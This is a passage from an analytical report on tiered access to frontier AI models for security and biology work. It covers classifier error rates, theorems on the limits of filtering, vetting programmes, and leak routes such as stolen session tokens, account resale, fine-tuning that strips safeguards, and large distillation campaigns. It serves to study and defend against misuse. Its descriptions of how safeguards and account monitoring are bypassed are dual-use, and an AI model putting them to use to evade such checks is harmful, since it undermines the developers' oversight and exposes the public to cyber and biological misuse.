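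The calculation also adds up everyone's gains and losses. A product of 19 could mean that millions of people are each wrongly refused once a year, or that a few thousand virologists can hardly use the model. The second outcome seems much worse, partly because those virologists might be working on vaccines.

### How often classifiers get it wrong

Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers that covered chemical weapons. In an automated test, a model with the classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. On real traffic, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation. The invented error rates above are therefore fairly realistic, although the test's jailbreak attempts may have been easier to recognise than a skilled attacker's.

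Cunningham and colleagues compared four later systems, which also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons:

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious bypasses found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
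| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Cost has fallen enough to make screening everything practical. The evidence that the last system is the hardest to bypass is weaker, because its bypass rate is based on one success in about 198,000 attempts. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on that system without finding a method that produced detailed enough answers to all eight target questions.

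A system with a low overall refusal rate can still refuse a large share of requests in one field, because the overall rate also counts requests about recipes, homework and love letters. If a system refused 0.05% of all requests, one request in 1,000 concerned virology, and all the refusals fell on those requests, it would refuse half of them.

*BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often Claude models refused to engage with toxin sequences and with benign ones. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the benign sequences, while Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins and only 6.6% of the benign sequences. A refusal from Opus 4.8 therefore raises the odds that a sequence is a toxin by a factor of about 11.5, compared with 2.2 for Sonnet 5 and 190 for the invented classifier. Haiku 4.5 refused none of the sequences. *BioFirewall* cautions that a refusal doesn't establish that the model screened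 the sequence, so these figures measure how the models behave, not how well they can identify toxins.

For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to accept more false alarms. SC Media reports that the safeguards blocked every offensive hacking task in tests where no one tried to evade them. An automated attacker that tried to evade them succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8. The tasks were mostly simple, and Anthropic had not seen successes on more realistic ones. In return, the safeguards triggered in up to 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic. A session can contain many requests, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% above.

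Many of the false alarms were avoidable. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a broad classifier that blocked almost all biology requests, because building a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August 2026 the company rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. Biology handovers fell by about 85%. Most of the improvement came from questions on topics such as symptoms and laboratory results, which are easy to distinguish from weapons work once someone has written rules for them. Virology and drug design remained restricted, and better rules will probably help less there.

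Harmful requests seem harder to tell from legitimate ones in cybersecurity. Anthropic tells Fable users to expect high handover rates even for routine security tasks. Its billing rules also suggest a difference. The company charges for some requests that its biology, distillation and frontier-model classifiers stop before any answer appears, and says these categories have its lowest false positive rates. It doesn't charge for requests that its cybersecurity classifiers stop at that point. Other companies have similar trouble. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across frontier models.

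### Filters that are weaker than the model

A classifier has to use less compute than the model it protects, which usually makes it less capable. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones.

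The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that take little computation to create but a set amount to solve. In the proof, the model has enough time to solve the puzzle and the filter doesn't, so the filter can't distinguish the prompts even though they affect the model differently.

Ball and colleagues prove that filtering answers rather than requests can also fail, because in some cases no efficient filter can tell harmful answers from harmless ones, even if it uses more computation than the model. This matters most when harm is difficult to judge, as with a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. Recognising instructions for a known weapon should usually be easier.

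These theorems show that impossible cases exist. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs are contrived, but respond that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. For example, thieves took more than $60 million in 2016 by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had seemed like a theoretical edge case.

The warning is fair, but the theorems don't give an error rate for any real classifier. Tiered access can be useful without a guarantee if the safeguards make misuse much rarer. The results are most worrying for biology, where missing one harmful request could lead to serious harm.

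The theorems also concern filters that work from outside the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that a reliable safeguard needs access to the model's internal workings. The probe of Cunningham and colleagues has some of this access because it uses the main model's activity, so the proofs don't directly apply to it. This is a reason to prefer such designs, though it doesn't make the probe reliable.

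### Matching subjects with credentials

If a defender and an attacker send identical text, a filter with no other information must treat them alike, even with unlimited computing power. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, therefore proposes using classifiers to identify the subject of an answer and a separate check to establish whether the user has the credentials for that subject.

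The developer first defines risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credentials that each requires. Everyday subjects require none. A detailed question about how antibodies recognise a virus might require affiliation with a research institution, and the system would still refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone. Wybitul suggests three responses:

| Situation | Response |
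|---|---|
| The answer clearly belongs to a restricted category and the user lacks the credential | Refuse, and explain which credential the user needs |
| The classification is uncertain | Answer, but keep more detailed logs and review the exchange afterwards |
| The user has the credential | Answer, with logs in the background |

This division of labour is sensible because a classifier can much more easily judge whether a request is about virology than whether the person wants to hurt someone. If a refusal names the missing credential, a legitimate user can also try to obtain it. But the credential only lowers the odds of harm, and the scheme still depends on where the developer draws the boundaries between subjects. Someone without an institutional affiliation may also have an equally good reason to ask. Wybitul acknowledges these unequal effects and the loss of privacy.

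He also proposes building the classifier into the model with gradient routing, the method for confining knowledge to chosen parameters. A small module would learn virology, and a gate would switch it on and trigger the credential check whenever the model needed that knowledge. This would avoid relying on a filter weaker than the model. But nobody has shown that it works in a large language model, and the developer would have to choose the categories before training.

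OpenAI's Daybreak programme is a simpler version in use, with model versions in place of detailed categories. Approved defenders in its Blue tier use the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters that screen security requests. The Red tier offers specialised models that OpenAI has also trained to refuse less. OpenAI measured how often each version completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login:

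| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters made almost no difference on this test, because Sol's trained refusals stopped nearly all the requests anyway. To create a useful tier for advanced security work, a developer therefore has to train a version of the model that will do the work, as well as switch off a classifier. The Blue tier may still help with secure code review and investigating attacks, which this test doesn't cover.

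The tiers differ much more in refusals than in ability. Sol in the Blue tier did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench with the standard limit of 300 turns. So a Red user's main gain on the requests in the table is that the model refuses less often.

Researchers who had passed OpenAI's checks complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing their requests. With GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI largely stopped judging advanced requests by their wording and relied more on identity checks, monitoring and limits on approved use.

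## Sorting users by identity and need

When a developer can tell little about a request's purpose from its wording, it can consider who is asking. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, a trusted access programme for security professionals, is a useful example because its published rules are detailed.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's public models block most security work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that for six months the company had made exceptions through two schemes. Project Glasswing gave organisations that secure critical software access to its restricted Mythos model, and the original Cyber Verification Program offered vetted professionals looser safeguards on other models. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded the second scheme into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the terms:

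| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
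| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced at least weekly | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

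Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Running a power grid doesn't qualify a company for it, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access.

All three tiers include the same models, among them Mythos 5.2, and differ only in safeguards. A freelance researcher with Defense Access can use the same model as a team testing flight systems, but with more of its security functions blocked. Anthropic therefore still needs classifiers to enforce the boundaries between tiers. This is probably hard, because checking whether a vulnerability is real (allowed in the lowest tier) often involves writing a small exploit, and exploit development belongs to the middle tier. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still run into blocks on permitted work.

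Some activities remain forbidden in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The rule about stated intent will mostly catch careless people, because attackers have no reason to state their intent.

### From application to withdrawal

Suppose a large retailer wants Red Team Access for its in-house team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. An owner or administrator of the retailer's Claude account submits one application for the whole organisation. That person shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and supplies the company's legal name, address and registration number.

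The retailer then has to show that it does this kind of work. Anthropic asks for proof of a security programme, such as a current ISO 27001 certificate or a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws and has run for at least a year. The retailer names the team and its lead, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs one piece of evidence about the team, which can be professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

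A security firm that tests other companies' systems can qualify with one strong credential, such as a recognised testing accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work.

During the review, Anthropic gives applicants any lower tier they qualify for. After the retailer is approved, an administrator has to assign the access to a particular group of users before anyone can use it, and can add only members of the team named in the application. In Claude Console, where companies manage their use of the API, every administrator also counts towards the limit of 75. If the retailer exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the access until it is back within it.

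Anthropic then keeps data from the team's use of the models to look for misuse, and by default people must be able to review what the automated systems flag. Organisations already exempt from data retention can use the programme for internal work without having their data kept, and Anthropic plans to let others keep the data in cloud storage they control. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as a bargain in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in exchange for fewer filters.

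Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. Applicants it rejects keep access to the public models and can reapply after seven days. The short wait helps people who uploaded the wrong certificate, but it also lets dishonest applicants find out fairly quickly which evidence works.

### OpenAI's terms for defenders

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives different users different models as well as different safeguards. According to OpenAI, Blue now reduces refusals on several general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Sol. All Red organisations can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but they need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

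OpenAI's newest general-purpose models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards in Blue. An independent researcher approved by both companies therefore gets looser safeguards on Anthropic's strongest models but not on OpenAI's. OpenAI reserves reduced refusals on its top models for organisations, while Anthropic lets individuals have them only for defensive work.

Individuals applying for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, which they need to sign in. OpenAI gave existing individual users until October 1, 2026 to meet the new account-security requirements. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the verification firm Persona may first check a company that applies, and OpenAI then decides whether the company is eligible and for which tier. Red customers must use single sign-on. By default,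 GPT-6 Cyber's API accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list.

As at Anthropic, an administrator has to enable the access. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, employees who sign in through ChatGPT must also turn on Daybreak before making a request; otherwise, the standard safeguards apply. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes OpenAI as warning that reduced safeguards carry risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". Keeping Daybreak normally off helps with both risks, since an agent doing routine work then has fewer dangerous functions available if it acts in unintended ways.

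### Trusted access for biology

OpenAI runs several programmes for biologists. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the company's general-purpose models, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of the specialised model, and *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites proposals for defensive projects.

| Programme or tier | What approved users get | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
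| Trusted Access for Biology Research | General-purpose models for legitimate biology | Organisations |
| Rosalind Discovery | An older GPT-Rosalind model for everyday science, with its own safeguards | Organisations, including some university laboratories |
| Rosalind Research | Newer and less restricted options for frontier biology, including GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass a further review |
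| Rosalind Biodefense | Free use of GPT-Rosalind through the API | Research teams, non-profits, and small and mid-sized companies with defensive projects |

OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users. This seems sensible if Research organisations have passed a more demanding review, because stricter monitoring can make up for some of what OpenAI doesn't know about Discovery users. Greatly relaxing the monitoring of Research users would be less sensible, since they also have the more dangerous tools.

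OpenAI first limited GPT-Rosalind to qualified companies in the United States and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026. Applicants must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and keep the model within a secure group of approved users.

The contract for Trusted Access for Biology Research makes customers responsible for much of the supervision. A customer must name someone to watch for insider threats and oversee use of the programme. It must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access, and OpenAI can suspend the customer without a refund. False information on the application counts as a material breach of contract.

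Unlike Daybreak, none of these programmes accepts applications from individuals working independently. This is probably reasonable, since most advanced biology happens in institutions that already have safety committees and controlled laboratories. In software, by contrast, independent researchers find many of the flaws. A mistake in biology could also do much more damage than one in software.

### One organisation with many uses

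The retailer from the earlier example may also use Claude to write its website, answer customers and summarise contracts. If Anthropic approved the whole company for Red Team Access, the model behind the customer chatbot could write exploits too. The company could keep a specialised penetration-testing program off its customer service computers, but a general-purpose model is already in use there, so the restriction has to apply to particular people and projects.

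Anthropic assigns special access by workspace in Claude Console and by employee role on its Enterprise plan. It recommends separate groups for each tier and no special access for everyone else. Companies can't assign special access to the default workspace, where someone might put a new project without thinking. OpenAI similarly excludes default API projects from Daybreak. Anthropic's smaller Team plan doesn't let a customer divide access among users, so Anthropic limits Team customers to the lowest tier, which applies to every user.

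Universities have the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI doesn't extend an approval to every department just because they all use the same email domain. Washington University in St. Louis, for example, gives its researchers GPT-Rosalind in a dedicated workspace, according to WashU IT.

These controls depend on administrators setting them up correctly. In some ChatGPT workspaces, an employee can have several roles, and turning off GPT-Rosalind in one role doesn't remove access if another role grants it. A scientist who moves from virology to marketing might keep access to this restricted model because an administrator overlooked the second role, a common kind of mistake in office software.

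A general-purpose model also covers many fields, and showing that a user can be trusted in one is little evidence that they can be trusted in another. The Cyber Verification Program changes only the cyber safeguards, so a verified penetration tester who asks an advanced virology question is subject to the same biology filter as anyone else. A drug company that wants to use the model for both security and virology would need to qualify for each. Separate qualification is the right approach, but every new dangerous field will need its own experts, forms and evidence, while a developer with one narrow model needs only one set.

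### Products that pass access to strangers

A company can also give its access away by building a product. If an approved security firm puts the model behind a public chat window, everyone who visits the website can ask it to write exploits, although Anthropic has checked only the firm. By default, approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems, independent bug bounty research and disclosure of flaws. Anthropic divides work for customers into three categories according to how much control the customer gets:

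| Type | What the customer can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed | Firms can apply |
| Constrained product | Use a defensive tool without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Firms can apply, with Defense Access and data retention only |
| Unconstrained product | Use any other product, such as one that accepts prompts | Not yet available |

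Each service or product needs separate approval, which takes about a week, and a firm that serves customers without it can lose its access.

In a managed service, a tester who has passed a background check decides what to ask the model. A constrained product has no such tester, so its design has to prevent misuse. A tool that sorts a company's security alerts would probably give an attacker little help. But if a tool scans any code its users upload for flaws, an attacker could upload someone else's code and get a list of targets without writing a prompt. Hiding the model's raw output wouldn't help much, because the attacker wants the finished report. The review therefore has to consider what the product produces and whose systems it can examine, as well as whether customers can prompt the model directly.

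OpenAI's ordinary Daybreak terms ban customer-facing use. TechRadar reports that a separate partner programme lets approved security companies, such as Cloudflare and Cisco, build the models into their own products and services. This gives the models' capabilities to many defenders who would never apply for access themselves, but it also means OpenAI depends partly on its partners to prevent misuse by their customers.

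### What verification can and can't establish

An identity check can establish that the applicant is a real person with a valid document. A business registration and a company email address are evidence of where the applicant works, and certificates or published research show what the person or team has done before. Together, these checks rule out a lot of casual misuse. For example, a teenager who wants to break into a school network will have trouble producing a security testing firm's accreditation.

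A security professional's credentials don't establish intent. A penetration-testing certificate shows that someone knows how to attack a system, but not whether they intend to do so legally. Credit for a disclosed vulnerability is slightly better evidence, because the person reported at least one flaw that they could perhaps have sold. But people can change their minds, and criminal groups or governments can pressure them. An honest employee can also unknowingly test a system that the client has no right to test.

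Anthropic asks some applicants to confirm that their tests have prior authorisation, but this confirmation is a promise about future work. Organisations also attest to their own security controls. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that users own or have explicit permission to test. A signed letter from the system's owner would be better evidence of permission, though the developer would have to verify both the letter and the owner.

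Verification gives users something to lose. A verified testing firm that misuses the model could lose its access, its clients and possibly its accreditation, while an anonymous attacker who loses an account can open another. If investigators later find evidence of an attack, retained data may also connect it to a named person. These risks deter people who expect to keep working in the field, but do much less to stop someone planning a single large crime.

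The caps on users limit how many people the developer has to trust, and each person adds a small risk. Suppose each approved user has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing the model or losing control of the account. If the risks are independent, a team of 25 has about a 2.5% chance of at least one incident in a year (1 − 0.999²⁵), and a team of 75 has about a 7.2% chance. With 200 teams of 75, or 15,000 users, the developer should expect about 15 incidents a year. The caps keep each team's risk low, but the total risk grows with every organisation the developer approves.

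### Leaks, stolen accounts and resale

In April 2026 a small group got access to Mythos Preview in the best-known leak of a restricted model, which did not involve a customer lying on an application. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location using information hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group gained access on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing.

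The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The known harm was therefore small, but a more dangerous group could have used the same route. Careful vetting of Glasswing's members did not keep the group out because it got in through a contractor's systems.

There is also a large trade in ordinary accounts. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a network, mostly serving developers in China, of account farms, sellers of phone numbers for sign-up checks and brokers who create false credentials. Some of its members exploit people who provide biometric data. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, adds that resellers pool API keys from many sources and sell access at a discount they fund by abusing free trials or using stolen credit cards.

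Companies have responded with stronger checks. Okta, a firm that sells login systems, notes that Anthropic began requiring a government ID and a live selfie for some new accounts in April 2026. In August, OpenAI announced plans to do more to keep unauthorised users out of Daybreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). But DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* reports that fraudsters also sell accounts that have already passed identity checks, so the ID and selfie can both be real without belonging to the account's eventual user.

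Attackers can also take over an account after its legitimate user has logged in. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* explains how malicious software copies the session token, a small piece of data that keeps a browser signed in. An attacker who reuses the token doesn't need the password or the second login step. Okta examined data stolen from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and found thousands of valid session tokens.

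Some of the programmes' security rules protect against stolen credentials better than others. A physical key makes it hard to steal a login but doesn't stop someone from reusing a stolen session. Limiting GPT-6 Cyber's API to approved internet addresses is more useful once a thief has an API key, unless the thief also controls a computer inside the company. Replacing keys weekly limits how long a stolen key works, but one stolen at a random point in the cycle still works for another three and a half days on average, which is plenty of time for an automated attack. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys, even in Defense Access.

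Account theft limits what stricter vetting can achieve. Suppose 99% of legitimate professionals can get access, while 0.1% of would-be attackers can pass the checks. Professionals are then 990 times as likely as attackers to have access. If another 1% of attackers can buy or steal an approved account, the ratio falls to 90 (99% divided by 1.1%). Stricter checks that only 0.01% of attackers could pass would raise it only to about 98. The developer would gain much more by protecting approved accounts.

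Criminals are probably using resold access in real attacks. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes NCSC officials as saying that attackers combine automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The effects ranged from outages to the takeover of systems. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that the attackers' main advantages were speed, persistence and low cost.

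This is good evidence that people can get around account controls, but weaker evidence that they can get around trusted tiers. The officials didn't separate attacks using resold access from those using open models, and neither news report connects the attacks to an account in a trusted programme. A reseller with an ordinary account can offer only what the public safeguards allow. Buyers also may not get the model they paid for. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center audited 17 proxy services and found widespread substitution of cheaper models. Access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with nearly 84% for the real model.

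An approved Red Team account would be worth much more to a criminal than an ordinary one, and the existing market suggests that people would know how to sell it. Such accounts are hard to get because there are few of them, they have stricter security, and the developer can watch them more closely. They will become less rare as the programmes admit more defenders.

### Which defenders get in

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (June 2026) complains that AI companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. It describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview, before the company extended access to more than 200 companies and governments. A security firm with access can find flaws that its competitors miss, and the developer that decides which firms get access also sells the model.

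Small teams struggle more to meet the requirements, even if nobody intends to favour large ones. A big company may already have a security certificate, background checks and managed laptops. A two-person firm can qualify for Red Team Access through Anthropic's route for smaller testers if both people have certifications, but a one-person firm without a stronger credential can't. OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which probably favours applicants with many customers or widely used software. OpenAI says, however, that a purchase or contract can't guarantee access.

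The October tiers partly address the complaint. Independent researchers, bug bounty hunters and volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply for Defense Access as individuals, with a target wait of two days. They don't need an employer or a certificate, but they do need a paid plan, and Mythos costs extra on the cheapest one. OpenAI offers individuals Blue on similar terms, although Blue helps little with advanced offensive work.

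In biology, OpenAI gives free access to users it selects. Rosalind Biodefense provides free API use to small companies, academics and non-profits, and OpenAI gives priority to projects with a clear plan for sharing their results. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences, among the first participants. Selected university laboratories in the United States can apply for free seats through a separate academic plan.

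In announcing its Cyber Mission, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that people who defend critical infrastructure and open-source software face "severe resource shortages". It launched a free service that regularly scans open-source projects with its strongest models. Volunteer maintainers can have their code scanned without passing an identity check for a restricted tier or learning how to direct the model. This is safer than giving out more accounts, and a maintainer with two spare hours a week may prefer it, though they still have to find time to fix the flaws.

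Vetting mistakes also hurt some people more than others. Anthropic has said it expects to decline some eligible applicants by mistake. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one user says they lost Blue access because of a fault that OpenAI had confirmed, then applied again and were found ineligible. Support staff reportedly couldn't restore the earlier result. This is one user's account and may be incomplete. A large customer with the same problem could call its OpenAI account manager, while an individual can mainly contact support or apply again.

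The present rules most clearly disadvantage independent exploit developers. Some of them find serious flaws and report them responsibly, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI accepts individual applications for the tier that covers their work. Both could admit developers with long public records of disclosure, perhaps with closer monitoring than a business would get. This would add some risk, but 50 flaws reported under a researcher's own name are better evidence of good intent than a year-old business registration.

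## Reuse of weights, outputs and products beyond a tier

Vetting users and filtering requests only work while people reach the model through the developer's own service. A capability can leave its tier when someone copies the weights, trains another model on the outputs, or combines harmless-looking help from the model with a less restricted one. These leaks are more serious with a general-purpose model than with a narrow one, because the leaked capability helps with almost any task.

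### Published weights and the models people make from them

A developer that publishes weights can no longer see what people ask the model, cut off someone who misuses it, or fix copies that people have already downloaded. If someone finds a new jailbreak, the developer can only publish a new version, and people who want to use the jailbreak will keep the old one.

Licences don't restore much control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly forbade it.

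Many users also change the model, producing what are called derivatives. They fine-tune it, compress it to fit a smaller computer or merge it with another model. The simplest kind of merging takes two models of the same design and averages their matching parameters:

θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two models, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the first model counts. Merging models this way needs no training data and very little computation.

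A safety evaluation of the original doesn't cover its derivatives. Twenty fine-tuned versions of one model can form 190 pairs, each with many possible values of α, so a developer couldn't test them all even if it knew they existed. Özcan and colleagues also point to evidence that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and that standard evaluations often miss the change. A school that adapts an open model to its curriculum might therefore rely on a safety report that no longer describes the model it runs.

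EU law doesn't close this gap. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training.

A developer can partly make up for this by acting as the attacker before release. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models in August 2025, fine-tuning them to be as capable as it could in biology and hacking and then testing the results. Such testing is a much better guide to what derivatives can do than testing the model with its refusals in place, but it can't account for training data and tools that don't exist yet.

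### Training a new model on permitted answers

Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. When an outsider distills a model without permission, the new model has none of the original's account checks or classifiers, and the outsider can publish its weights.

In 2026 several American developers said that others were distilling their models on a large scale. OpenAI told Congress in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

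The figures in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) are much larger. The periods differ, so the last column of the table gives a rough daily average.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
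| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Over two weeks in July, DeepSeek produced about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Some of that increase may come from better detection.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese model makers mostly go through proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. Uren (2026) explains in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Chinese users can pay 70% to 90% less than the official price, partly because the proxies sell records of their conversations to model makers. The Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts. Stricter vetting of SenseTime's own accounts would not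 have prevented this, because the transcripts came from other people's conversations.

People also gained access to models through other companies' products. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of one person and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic had never vetted this user, who did not know the model was Claude.

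### How much a distilled model gains

Anthropic says its own research found that a model distilled from another model's answers can help someone reach dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when those answers contain little about either subject, because the new model picks up general reasoning. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that open models trained on a safeguarded model's permitted answers recovered about 40% of the gap in harmful capability between them and an unrestricted frontier model. Even a classifier that judged every exchange correctly would therefore let some dangerous capability through.

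It is less certain how much the Chinese models owe to distillation. In a joint advisory, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six companies and call distillation "the critical core" of their development. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* instead describes the gains as uneven, with large improvements mainly where a company lacks its own training methods for a skill. It also notes that most distillation is fairly harmless work such as refining existing data.

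Exchange counts can't settle this, since a model probably learns less from a million requests to tidy up data than from a million worked solutions to hard problems. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, even though Anthropic released that model in September 2025.

The agencies also state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, the data probably went into the last stages of training, because Fable had been on the market for at most a few weeks when government testers assessed K3 in July. Moonshot later published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which it built on K3. Some of what Fable's safeguards were protecting may therefore have reached a model that anyone can download, through answers that the safeguards allowed.

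### Monitoring across accounts

A single account in a distillation campaign can look ordinary. Uren describes a letter to American lawmakers in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who used more than 25,000 accounts. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which an office worker could easily produce. The prompts are also often harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning.

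The pattern appears only when the developer compares accounts. Thousands of them may send variations of the same prompt, pay with the same cards or become active at the same times. Anthropic tries to trace such accounts to one organisation and act against them together. This is more effective than banning accounts one by one. But when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

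The companies also spread their requests over several developers and cloud services, so each provider sees only part of a campaign. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, and the American agencies recommend that more companies do so. Comparing accounts in the same way could help catch someone who splits a weapons project into innocent-looking questions, though 50 questions would be much harder to notice than a campaign of millions of requests.

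Anthropic has also tried to make Claude's answers less useful for training. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic also stops API users from editing the earlier parts of a conversation around that reasoning, which is a common way to extract it. It calls this measure preserved thinking, and applies it to new API accounts on several models and to every API account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic acknowledges that some developers had legitimate reasons for such edits, and offers them other ways to do the same work.

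According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that the new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes this as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. A cut of that size to Alibaba's average would still leave the equivalent of 16,000 to 160,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic's research found that distillation can produce significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The estimate also excludes any harvesting that Anthropic fails to detect.

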